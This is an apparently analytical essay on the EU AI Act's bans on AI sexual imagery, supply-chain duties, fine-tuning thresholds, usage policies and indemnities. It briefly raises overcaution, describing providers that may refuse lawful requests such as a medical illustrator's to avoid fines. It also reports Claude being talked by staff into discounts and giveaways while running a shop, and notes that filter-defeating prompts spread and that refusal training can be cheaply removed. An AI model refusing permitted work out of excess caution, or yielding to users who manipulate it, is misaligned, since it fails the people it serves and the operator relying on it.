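Recital 12 narrows the bans by excluding realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, so point (ba) would not cover them, even if the women had not consented. The recital also excludes cartoonish depictions, and edits to an existing intimate picture that leave it no more explicit, such as a new background.

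Testing creates a practical problem for point (bb), because a provider may need to try to produce child sexual abuse material to find out whether its safeguards work. Recital 13 allows for such tests where national law provides a defence, so a provider that tests in several countries would have to check the law in each.

### The narrower test for deployers

A deployer breaks the new bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so accidental results don't count. The system's intended use doesn't matter, nor does whether the deployer had to defeat its safeguards. An advertising agency that uses an unguarded image generator to make product photographs doesn't break the bans, even if the generator's provider does.

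This is more lenient than the Commission's reading of the older bans, which covers any misuse. The leniency makes sense because an agency can control what it asks for but can't inspect the training data or test the filters. It would therefore be unfair to hold the agency responsible for missing filters.

Many people who make these pictures may not be deployers, because the Act exempts purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude crimes from that exemption, but whether making a picture is a crime depends on national law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise fabricated sexual images of adults only if someone makes them public. If a teenager makes one and keeps it on a phone, the provider may be the only party with a duty under the AI Act. This is probably the best practical reason for a rule on providers.

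### Three products under the test

A dedicated "nudifier" app, sold for undressing people in photographs, falls under the ban because of its intended purpose. Its maker can't avoid the ban by asking users to upload only pictures of consenting adults. Under Recital 12, the provider of a system intended for such images should distribute it in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and proved.

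Enforcement will be harder than the legal analysis. On 3 December 2026, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, but the fines may not deter small operators. The maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of EUR 35 million and 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so a company with a turnover of EUR 2 million faces at most EUR 140,000.

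The European Commission has also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. People find the apps through these companies. Britain relies on criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on new offences that cover nudification tools.

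An image generator with safeguards is meant to pass the test. Suppose its provider has removed sexual images from the training data, blocks requests to undress people, checks the results before showing them, and acts on complaints. If a determined user gets one prohibited picture after hours of trying, that probably doesn't show that the provider broke the law, though the user has broken the ban on use if he counts as a deployer. If a phrase that defeats the filter then spreads online and people report it, the provider has to repair the filter, but it is not clear how quickly.

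An open-weight model without safeguards is the most difficult case among these products. If anyone can download it and make prohibited images with ordinary prompts, the model seems to fail, because the outcome is foreseeable, users don't have to modify the model, and there are no safeguards. But Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a file of weights without an interface may be only a model. A company that builds an app around it would then be the provider of the system and answer for the missing safeguards. If the original developer publishes the model together with a working image tool, the developer largely loses that defence.

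The developer might also argue that it never placed anything on the market. The Act's definition covers models supplied for free, but only in the course of a commercial activity. The argument would be hard to make for a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers, but it might work for a hobbyist who shares one.

### Whether the older bans still require safeguards

The new bans state a duty that the Commission had only inferred for the older ones.

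| Point | Older bans, as the Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret them | New bans, under Article 5(1a) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force of the provider's duty | Non-binding guidance | Binding law |
| When the provider has to act before release | Prohibited behaviour or direct use is reasonably likely | The outcome is foreseeable, reproducible and available without significant technical modification |
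| Standard for safeguards | Effective and verifiable, if feasible and proportionate | Reasonable and adequate, to prevent the outcome reliably |
| Misuse after release | Respond once aware of it | Correct misuse that somebody has observed or reported |
| Deployer's breach | Any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice | Use for the purpose of making the material |

A provider accused under one of the older bans could argue that Parliament and the Council evidently knew how to write a duty to install safeguards but included one in only two prohibitions, so the others impose no such duty.

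The argument is weaker than it looks, because paragraph 1a narrows the two bans it applies to. It makes supply illegal "only" under the listed conditions, whereas the bans would otherwise apply with or without safeguards. By narrowing these two bans, the legislature did not decide anything about the other eight. Recital 11 also lists clarifying providers' and deployers' obligations among the reasons for the amendment. The Commission describes its new draft guidelines as a complement to the 2025 guidelines, so it has apparently not abandoned paragraphs 39 to 41 of the earlier document.

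Whether the older bans support a duty to take precautions depends on their wording. The ban on manipulation applies where a system has the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Good intentions don't answer a charge about effects, so a duty to take precautions fits that text well. The ban on emotion recognition does not mention effects, and its phrase "for this specific purpose" favours the provider.

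The vendor of the employer's assistant would therefore have a reasonable defence if an authority tried to fine it only because the product can read faces. Its defence would be weaker if it had ignored complaints about the employer. Continuing to supply customers after learning how they use the product starts to look like supplying it for that purpose, though the Court of Justice would have to decide whether it is.

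### Objections to the provider's duty

Critics can fairly complain that the new test is vague. "Foreseeable", "reproducible", "significant", "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" are all open to dispute, and a company that misjudges them risks the Act's highest fines. Defenders can reply that a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date, and that providers would do only what was on the list. According to Recital 14, the word "reasonable" protects providers by keeping the interference with their business proportionate.

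That reply is convincing about the drafting but not about the timing, because providers already have to meet the standard while the official explanation of it is still a draft. The Commission published its draft guidelines on the day the bans began to apply and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

The duty may also make providers block too much. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban but wanted it drafted carefully so that it would not apply to legitimate uses. Recital 12 of the final text partly addresses this concern by leaving room for medical images, virtual try-on of clothes that exposes no intimate parts, and artistic nudes that do not realistically depict an identifiable person. But the AI Act fines providers for blocking too little and not for blocking too much, so a cautious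 company may refuse a medical illustrator's lawful request because losing one customer costs less than an investigation.

Open-source developers complain instead that they can't filter requests, close accounts or take a model back once others have copied it. Only two of the safeguards in recital 12, data cleaning and refusal training, stay in the weights after a download, and users can undo much of the refusal training by fine-tuning. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't help these developers, because it doesn't cover prohibited practices.

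Recital 12 adjusts corrective measures to the method of release, so an open-source developer might be expected to clean its data thoroughly, test the model before release and fix the next version, but not to control copies it can't monitor. The developer chose the training data and published the weights knowing that it could not recall them. Expecting these precautions is fair for sexual images, because leaving nudity out of the training data makes the prohibited outcome much harder to get. Emotion recognition has no comparable remedy, because a model that can describe a photograph can usually describe a frown, and removing that ability would damage many lawful uses.

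### Extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 places further duties on the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider has to:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
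- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from how people use the model;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These duties apply whatever a customer's contract permits, which makes them the Act's broadest requirement that a model provider consider how others might use its model. However, they concern large-scale harm, so they would be unlikely to cover one employer's analysis of its team calls.

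A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that the code requires providers to assign internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

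According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in July 2025, five months before the Grok images. Sexual images are not among the chapter's four named risks, and the AI Office could not fine model providers until August 2026.

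## The case for dividing duties by control and information

A vendor can add a safeguard to its assistant for every customer at once, but it doesn't know which job an employer is filling or what makes a good applicant for it. The employer knows both, but it can't see how the model works. Neither company alone can manage the risks of using the assistant to rank applicants. On this view, the law should give each task to the company best placed to do it, and make each company pass on what the others need to know.

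### Why neither side can do it alone

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes this case for AI agents specifically. Model providers usually have more money and technical expertise, while the companies closer to the use understand the setting. Some problems, such as a model's tendency to repeat sensitive training data, are more efficient to fix once in the model than in every product built on it. Others appear only after somebody gives the model particular tools and permissions, so its provider can't fully anticipate them.

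An experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues shows how much an AI model's performance can depend on its setting. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, which lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. With newer models and better oversight tools, the shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then ran a shop at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two offices are a small sample, and journalists may try harder than most customers to make the system fail. But even though Anthropic had made the model and watched it do the same job in its own offices, it could not predict how the shop would do elsewhere.

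Scholars of AI supply chains say that many companies can't see the whole chain they belong to. In 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called this limit a company's "accountability horizon". Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) applies the idea to the AI Act. A company that builds a recruiting tool on Microsoft's Copilot, for example, deals with Microsoft and may have no contact with OpenAI, whose model Copilot uses.

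### Three duties to share information

The Act contains three duties of this kind. The duty on model makers has applied since August 2025. The two in Article 25 belong to the high-risk rules, so they start applying to recruitment in December 2027.

| Provision | Who must share | With whom | What | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | The maker of a general-purpose model | Companies that intend to build the model into their own systems | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations | Open-source models that meet certain conditions and pose no systemic risk |
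| Article 25(2) | The original provider of a system that somebody else has made high-risk | The new provider | Documentation, known failures and access for testing | Providers that have clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one |
| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of systems, models, tools, services, components or processes | The provider of the high-risk system that uses them | Whatever help the provider needs to comply, as set out in a written agreement | Free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models |

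The European Commission's *Annex XII* page sets out the minimum content of the model maker's documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policies, the licence, the number of parameters, the formats of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The annex doesn't list test results, error rates or differences in how the model treats groups of people, which a company building a recruiting tool would most want to know. Evaluation results belong in a separate technical file, which the maker must give to the authorities on request, according to Better Regulation's copy of Article 53.

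The documentation must also give builders a "good understanding" of what the model can and can't do. That could mean including test results, but Gardhouse and colleagues find the requirement too vague. A maker could write that its model performs well on a broad range of tasks and add some general caveats, and builders would have few ways under the Act to demand more.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it agree to give builders who ask the further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. They also agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, which could help in a dispute over a model that its maker has since replaced. But the code is voluntary, Meta has refused to sign it, and signatories may still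 protect their trade secrets.

### The duty to help a new provider

Article 25(2) covers the employer in the running example, which has probably become the provider of a high-risk system by using a general assistant to rank applicants. The vendor then has to cooperate closely with it. The AI Omnibus spelled out what this includes, where relevant, in three items that the AI Act Service Desk reproduces:

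- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The vendor might know, for instance, that its assistant favours CVs near the start of a long request. The employer could then shuffle the CVs, run the request several times and compare the results, which it probably wouldn't have thought to do otherwise. With technical access, the employer could test a fixed version of the assistant, so that an update mid-test didn't spoil the comparison. These items would help with much of what Punzi and colleagues found hard to document from the outside. But their hypothetical company built its tool directly on a model, so it would have to rely on the other two duties.

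The vendor owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception presumably removes only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, since the rest of the sentence containing it refers only to those. Read literally, it cancels all of paragraph 2, including the sentence under which the original vendor stops being the provider. A vendor that forbade the conversion would then remain the provider of the converted system, which can't be the intention.

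### Whether the exception rewards a ban on paper

Suppose two vendors sell similar assistants, and customers of both use them to rank applicants. One vendor permits this use and has to prepare documentation, disclose failures and arrange access for testing. The other prohibits it with a sentence in its terms and owes no help. Article 25(2) therefore leaves the second vendor better off, although its assistant ranks applicants just as readily and it collects the same subscriptions. Its customers still become providers because they changed the assistant's purpose, whatever the terms say, and they have to meet the same requirements without its help.

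There are good reasons to have some exception. A vendor that designed its assistant for drafting letters may have no useful evidence about hiring, and without an exception, any customer could oblige it to support a business it never wanted to enter. Employers also know to look for another product when a vendor clearly refuses. But these reasons hardly apply to a vendor whose terms forbid ranking applicants while its sales staff demonstrate that use.

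Schnurr proposes a test that would separate the two, although he proposes it for Article 25(4), which has no such exception. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms. But doing so would not protect a supplier that had a contract concerning the high-risk system if its marketing or the circumstances showed that it knew of the use and accepted it. Schnurr wants to stop suppliers from escaping their duties through "superficial declarations".

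The same test would improve Article 25(2) but leave a gap, because it is hard to show that a vendor accepted a use if it never looks at how customers use its assistant. The exception would be fairer if it also depended on whether the vendor had taken reasonable steps to discourage the use, such as showing a warning when someone uploads a batch of CVs and asks for a ranking. The present text requires only a clear statement from the vendor. Whether that statement in the terms also keeps the assistant itself out of the high-risk category is a separate question.

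### What suppliers should put in the agreement

Article 25(4) leaves the content of the written agreement largely to the parties, though the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. Schnurr suggests that, at a minimum, a supplier should share everything relevant to compliance that the provider of the high-risk system can't reasonably find out for itself. This minimum follows from dividing duties by information.

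Under this division, the vendor wouldn't have to check whether the assistant's shortlists match those of experienced recruiters, because the employer can do that. The vendor would have to say what kinds of data it used for training, what it did to correct bias, and what tends to make the assistant perform worse. It should also tell the employer about updates and about serious incidents at other customers without being asked, since the employer can't ask about events it doesn't know of. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't see the supplier's logs either.

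Suppliers need some protection too. Schnurr would let them decline requests that don't relate to a specific duty under the Act, because a vendor with thousands of customers could otherwise spend its time answering speculative questions. He also suggests that a supplier could show very sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for either arrangement. An employer that never sees the evidence also has to rely on someone else's judgment of it.

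None of this helps with the employer's analysis of its video calls, which is illegal however well the vendor documents the model.

### When fine-tuning makes a customer a model provider

The employer might go further and train the model on its own past hiring decisions. It would then know what was in the new data, which the original maker would not. The Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission addressed the question in its guidelines of July 2025. They are not binding but will guide its enforcement, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

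Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS explains that, as a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification takes more than a third as many computing operations as training the original. If the company doesn't know how many that was, it can use a fixed threshold, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk.

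Hardly any employer will come near these numbers. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the employer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, going through them once:

6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^7 tokens = 6 × 10^18 operations

If the original training took 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than 500,000 times as much. The threshold is deliberately high. In *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be unduly burdened for making small changes.

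A company that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own modification, such as the new data and training methods. This fits the division by information, because the original maker can still describe the rest of the model. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to the modification's effect, which makes the threshold weak. Removing much of a model's refusal training takes very little computing power, and so does training a model to copy a company's past hiring decisions, including any prejudice in them. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a change below it is significant, but a company that relies on the threshold will probably assume that it has no duties as a model provider.

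This matters less than it seems for the employer, which is already the provider of a high-risk system and so has to manage the quality of its training data. The gap is larger for uses that are not high-risk, where perhaps nobody has to document how fine-tuning changed the model.

### Two supervisors for one use

The Act divides supervision along similar lines. The AI Office supervises a vendor that made its own model, and a national authority supervises an independent employer. Under the exceptions in Article 75, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, national authorities still supervise systems related to the regulated products in Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform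 or search engine, whoever made the model.

This division makes some sense because the AI Office can look at a problem that affects an assistant's customers in all 27 member states, while a national authority is better placed to visit an employer and interview its recruiters.

If repurposing makes the employer the provider of the ranking system, the system and the model have different providers, so the national authority would probably supervise the employer in both its roles. The wording of Article 75 leaves some doubt, because it refers to the company that *developed* the system, and an employer that only typed requests into a chat window has not developed anything.

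To judge the ranking, the national authority may need information that only the vendor has. If it suspects that the vendor has broken the Act, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Under the code of practice, the AI Office can also request model documentation for a national authority checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. Both routes depend on the AI Office's capacity. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work, and enforcement is only part of that work.

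The same division affects a rejected applicant who wants to complain. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office's complaints tool for AI systems accepts only complaints about systems under the office's exclusive supervision, and the office tells people when their complaint falls outside that. An applicant is unlikely to know whether the company that sold the assistant also made the model, and may have to complain twice.

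### An agent built from several companies' parts

The employer at least has only one vendor to ask. Suppose it replaces the assistant with a recruitment agent that a software company has built from other companies' parts. One company's tool extracts text from CVs, a second company's model compares applicants, a third company's writes the summaries, and a search engine checks former employers. All of it runs on a fourth company's cloud.

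The agent can treat people unfairly even when each part works as described. The extraction tool might lose the dates in CVs with two columns, and the model that compares applicants might treat missing dates as years without work. Neither supplier's documentation would mention a bias against two-column CVs, because neither part has one on its own. Somebody has to test the whole agent, and only the software company or the employer can do that.

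Schnurr considers two ways for information to reach the provider of such a system. In a bilateral arrangement, the provider makes a separate agreement with every supplier. In a chain, each company deals only with its direct suppliers and passes on what it learns. The wording of Article 25(4) points to bilateral agreements, but Schnurr prefers the chain, because a provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about. A recital that refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider" gives his reading some support.

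The chain is more practical, but Article 25(4) doesn't clearly oblige the model maker to help the software company in the middle. It obliges suppliers to help the provider of the high-risk system. The software company would have to secure the information through its own contracts, and a small company may have little bargaining power against a large model maker. Details can also get lost at every step.

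The search engine is a harder case still, because the agent may connect to it only while running. The search engine's operator may therefore never learn that it is contributing to a hiring decision, and a written agreement is hardly possible. Yet the operator doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, because offering a service for free is not the same as offering it under an open-source licence.

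Schnurr would exclude such services by limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. He fears that requirements for high-risk AI would otherwise spread to ordinary digital services. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap in how the law covers the same companies. Toolmakers often strongly influence what an agent can do, but they are neither model providers nor system providers, so little in the Act applies to them apart from these agreements.

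Schnurr is right about the search engine, which answers millions of unrelated queries and would gain nothing from knowing about one employer. His rule works less well for the tool that extracts the CVs. If the software company bought it under a general contract that doesn't mention recruitment, the toolmaker might have no duty, even though the tool's mistakes can make applicants look unemployed. In the same paper, Schnurr suggests judging a request for information by how much the supplier's part affects the system's risks. That test would also be a better way to decide which suppliers have a duty, though companies would find it harder to apply than a rule about contracts.

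Dividing duties by control would also mean requiring more of deployers. They choose an agent's tools, permissions and working environment, and Gardhouse and colleagues think deployers may have more control over the agent than anyone else. Yet the Act requires comparatively little of them. A provider has to design the system for human oversight and tell deployers what measures to take, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act clearly requires deployers to carry out complex measures. This reading is open to question, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions. A clear rule would settle the point by requiring whoever gives an agent access to a recruitment inbox to limit what it can do there.

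### Whether everyone can point to someone else

The main objection to sharing duties is that it gives every company an excuse. The employer can say the vendor never disclosed the fault, the vendor can say the employer never tested for it, and the toolmaker can say it didn't know about the use in hiring. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of many hands, in which it becomes hard to say who is responsible for an outcome because many people contributed to it. Gardhouse and colleagues find the problem especially serious for AI agents, because no company has a complete view of the risks.

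Tracing responsibility further doesn't necessarily help. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, would trace it past the companies to everyone whose judgment went into the model, including the people who wrote its training data and ranked its answers. On its own, this would increase the number of people held responsible. But Singhal also says that people should answer according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that standard, a contractor who once ranked answers for a model maker bears almost no responsibility, but the manager who approved the ranking guidelines might bear some.

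The Act keeps one company responsible for the whole system. The duties to share information don't reduce the provider's duties, so an employer that has become the provider can't excuse a missing risk assessment by blaming the vendor. This prevents the worst outcome, in which nobody is responsible, but the responsible company may be the one that knows least about the system. The exception in Article 25(2) makes this worse, because it can leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help.

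Separate duties at least make it easier to check who did what. An authority can ask whether the vendor disclosed a failure it knew about, whether the software company passed the information on and whether the employer tested the result. Failing to keep the required documentation is a breach in itself, so the authority doesn't have to prove which company caused an unfair ranking. A rejected applicant seeking compensation has a harder task, because a missing document doesn't prove that the ranking kept anyone from getting the job.

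## The case for leaving the division to contract

The employer and the vendor of its assistant already divide many of these tasks by contract. The contract sets out what the employer may do with the assistant, who must keep the employer's staff within those limits, and who pays if an outsider sues. On this view, the law should mostly leave that division alone, because the two companies can judge it better than a legislature.

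### Why the companies might do it better

A bank with a large compliance department might want a cheap assistant and do its own testing. A shoe retailer might prefer to pay more for a tested function for ranking job applicants, with documentation and some cover against claims. If a statute gives the vendor the same duties towards both, the bank pays for help it doesn't need. A contract also lets the vendor price risk. If ranking applicants leads to more lawsuits than drafting letters, the vendor can refuse to allow that use or charge more for it, and employers see part of the cost before they decide whether to use the model that way.

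Contracts also change faster than statutes. The changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries, the first from February 2021. The European Commission proposed the AI Act two months after that entry, and the Act's high-risk rules for recruitment won't apply until December 2027. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications. Two weeks after dropping that rule, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. A legislature would probably need years to make a change that large.

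A provider can also forbid uses that are legal. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans emotion recognition in every setting, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore can't use Anthropic's models to analyse its customers' voices for anger, even where the AI Act would allow it.

It is hard to find anyone who wants contracts to replace the AI Act's duties altogether. The view appears mostly in companies' terms, and the French developer Mistral AI has gone further than most. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) assign roles under the Act. They state that Mistral AI is the provider of its own products but never of a product that a customer builds with them, and that it supplies no high-risk systems. If a customer turns one of its systems into a high-risk one, Mistral AI promises reasonable information for the customer's conformity assessment, as far as its trade secrets allow.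 Article 25(2) would have let a vendor avoid that duty by clearly ruling out the conversion, so here the contract gives the customer more than the law guarantees. However, the terms set no deadline for this help, whereas Mistral AI normally answers questions about its models within 14 days.

Among researchers, Chae, Kim and colleagues come closest to the view that the division of responsibility should be left to contract. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), they want licences to carry binding use restrictions for models that anyone can download, combined with better safety documentation. The AI Act also relies on some contracts, such as the written agreement between a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system.

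### How an acceptable-use policy works

The main contractual tool for controlling how a model is used is the acceptable-use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had the longest list at the time, with 69. Developers make a policy binding by including it in their terms of service or in the model's licence. A model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but customers don't normally promise to follow it.

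Anthropic forbids many uses outright, including weapons development, sexual images of people who haven't consented, and scoring people's trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent. It allows other uses, such as recruitment, under conditions. If an employer uses Anthropic's products to screen, rank, advance or reject candidates, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it properly before the employer acts on it. The employer must also tell the candidates that it used AI.

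Suppose the assistant picks five of forty applicants and a recruiter reads only those five CVs. Nobody has reviewed the 35 rejections. Anthropic's condition covers rejections as well as recommendations to advance someone, so the employer has probably broken it. Anthropic waives the review for certain decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but hiring is not on that list. Internal summaries are exempt as long as they are not the final recommendation. This leaves some of the same uncertainty as the Act does about a recruiter who asks for a summary and gets something close to a ranking.

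An employer that meets the provider's conditions remains subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules, so it could follow Anthropic's policy fully and still lack a conformity assessment.

The restrictions have to reach people who never deal with the provider. Anthropic applies its policy directly to the end users of products that contain its models, while OpenAI works through its customers. The services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 makes a business customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do in a product it has built, and bars it from permitting them to break the policies. A software company that sells a recruiting tool built on OpenAI's model therefore needs matching terms with its own customers. Otherwise the company can be in breach because of something an employer did and have no claim against that employer.

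The usual sanction is loss of access. If one employee breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that employee's account, and can suspend it directly if the customer is slow. If the customer is at fault, OpenAI can limit or suspend the whole service, normally after trying to give notice. Anthropic can also warn a customer or slow down its access. A company whose recruitment depends on the assistant may fear a suspension more than a distant fine, but the threat works only if providers notice breaches and act on them.

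As Klyman pointed out in 2024, the AI Act requires model providers to disclose their acceptable-use policies but not to enforce them. China's rules for generative AI services do require providers to act against illegal use, for example by warning or suspending users. In the EU, the policy remains a private commitment, though a provider that never enforces it may still break other duties, such as those in the new bans on sexual images.

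### Five policies compared

The table compares Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which covers a family of open-weight models released that year, with four general policies: the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025).

| Provider | Ranking job applicants | Emotion recognition | Biometric surveillance | Military use |
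|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requires review by a qualified person and disclosure to applicants | Bans it, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans tracking people without consent, including by facial recognition | Bans weapons work and battlefield management, but may agree other limits with governments |
| OpenAI | Requires human review of high-stakes decisions | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans real-time remote identification in public, and facial recognition databases without consent | Bans weapons work, and requires approval for national security uses |
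| Google | Requires human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights | No specific rule | Bans tracking people without consent, and using biometric data without any consent the law requires | No specific rule |
| Mistral AI | No specific rule, but bans promoting discrimination | No specific rule | No specific rule, but bans content that invades privacy | Bans content related to weapons development, the military and warfare |
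| Meta, for Llama 4 | Bans discrimination and other unlawful conduct in employment | No specific rule, but bans inferring sensitive information without a legal right | Same rule on sensitive information | Bans military and warfare uses |

All five policies also prohibit illegal activity. An employer in the EU that infers its employees' emotions from video calls therefore breaks all five, whether or not emotion recognition appears in the text. The specific rules matter most for uses that are legal, or legal only in some countries.

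OpenAI's clause on emotions matches Article 5 closely, down to the exception for medical and safety reasons. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a help page, lists the older prohibitions and tells customers to comply with them. Here the contract seems to have followed the statute, which weakens the argument that companies will find good rules on their own. But OpenAI's policy also applies to customers outside the EU, so it extends the European rule to places where no legislature has adopted it.

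Providers' policies differ, so if Anthropic forbids the call centre's analysis of its customers, the call centre can look for a provider that allows it. Klyman warned that such variety could fragment the supply chain. The software company in the earlier example built its recruitment agent from several companies' models, so it may have to satisfy a different policy at each step. It would probably follow the strictest one throughout.

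Broad wording also causes trouble. OpenAI allows employment decisions with human review, but it bans evaluating or classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". Ranking applicants by experience is presumably fine. If the recruiter asks for the five most conscientious and sociable candidates, that looks like evaluating personal traits, and human review wouldn't make that acceptable. The employer can't take the question to a regulator, because OpenAI wrote the rule and interprets it. A customer can, however, appeal to OpenAI against its decisions.

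Meta also doesn't license the multimodal models in Llama 4, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. These companies may use products that others have built on the models, but they may not build their own. For a European employer that wants to download a model to analyse video calls, this restriction matters more than any rule about emotions.

### Indemnities in both directions

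An acceptable-use policy determines who broke the contract. Who pays when an outsider brings a claim depends largely on the indemnities.

Providers mainly cover intellectual property claims. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers of its Copilot services against copyright claims over what the services generated. IBM and Google made similar offers within weeks, and OpenAI followed, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI Created Content*. The current version, in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), covers API customers and organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT for Healthcare. It applies if a third party claims that their use of an output infringes its intellectual property. OpenAI loses this obligation in six situations:

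- The customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe.
- The customer switched off or ignored OpenAI's filters, citations or safety features.
- Someone modified the output or combined it with another company's products.
- The customer had no right to use the material it put in.
- The claim concerns trademarks and the customer's use of the output in trade.
- The output came from a third party's content.

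The exclusion for modified output could be very wide. Most companies edit generated text before they publish it, as a careful company should, so on a literal reading they could lose their indemnity. A court might limit the exclusion to cases in which the edit caused the infringement, but the terms don't contain that limit. OpenAI also gives no indemnity for test versions or for its synthetic voice tool.

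ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Meta promises to cover damages that a court finally awards against paying API customers in certain third-party claims, including claims over Meta's training data. A customer that settles out of court has no such award for Meta to cover.

Customers promise much more in return. Under the services agreement, OpenAI can recover from the customer if a third party's claim relates to use that broke the agreement, an application the customer built, or the customer's content. ConductAtlas' *Llama API Terms of Service* records that developers using Meta's API must cover claims over their apps, their use of it, their breaches of the agreement, and their actual or alleged violations of law. ConductAtlas also quotes a Google clause requiring business users to cover claims about their content or their use of the services.

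This pattern makes sense because the provider chose the training data and faces much the same copyright risk with every customer, so it can estimate the cost and spread it. It can't estimate the risk of unfair hiring decisions by thousands of employers whose jobs and applicants it has never seen. The contracts therefore roughly follow the division by control and information. But they follow it poorly when an unfair ranking comes from a bias in the model, because the vendor had more control over that bias than the employer did, and none of these provider indemnities clearly covers it. Bargaining power probably explains some of the difference in coverage.

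### Who pays a claim for EUR 500,000

In a hypothetical case, the employer pays its vendor EUR 60,000 a year for the assistant. Their contract follows the structure of OpenAI's agreement, which limits each side's total liability to the previous twelve months' fees but excludes indemnities from that limit. The employer's recruiters rank applicants with the assistant, and nobody reviews the results, although the contract requires a review. A group of rejected applicants sues the vendor and wins EUR 500,000.

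The vendor pays the applicants and then turns to the employer. Because the use broke the contract, the indemnity applies:

EUR 500,000 paid by the vendor − EUR 500,000 recovered from the employer = EUR 0 for the vendor

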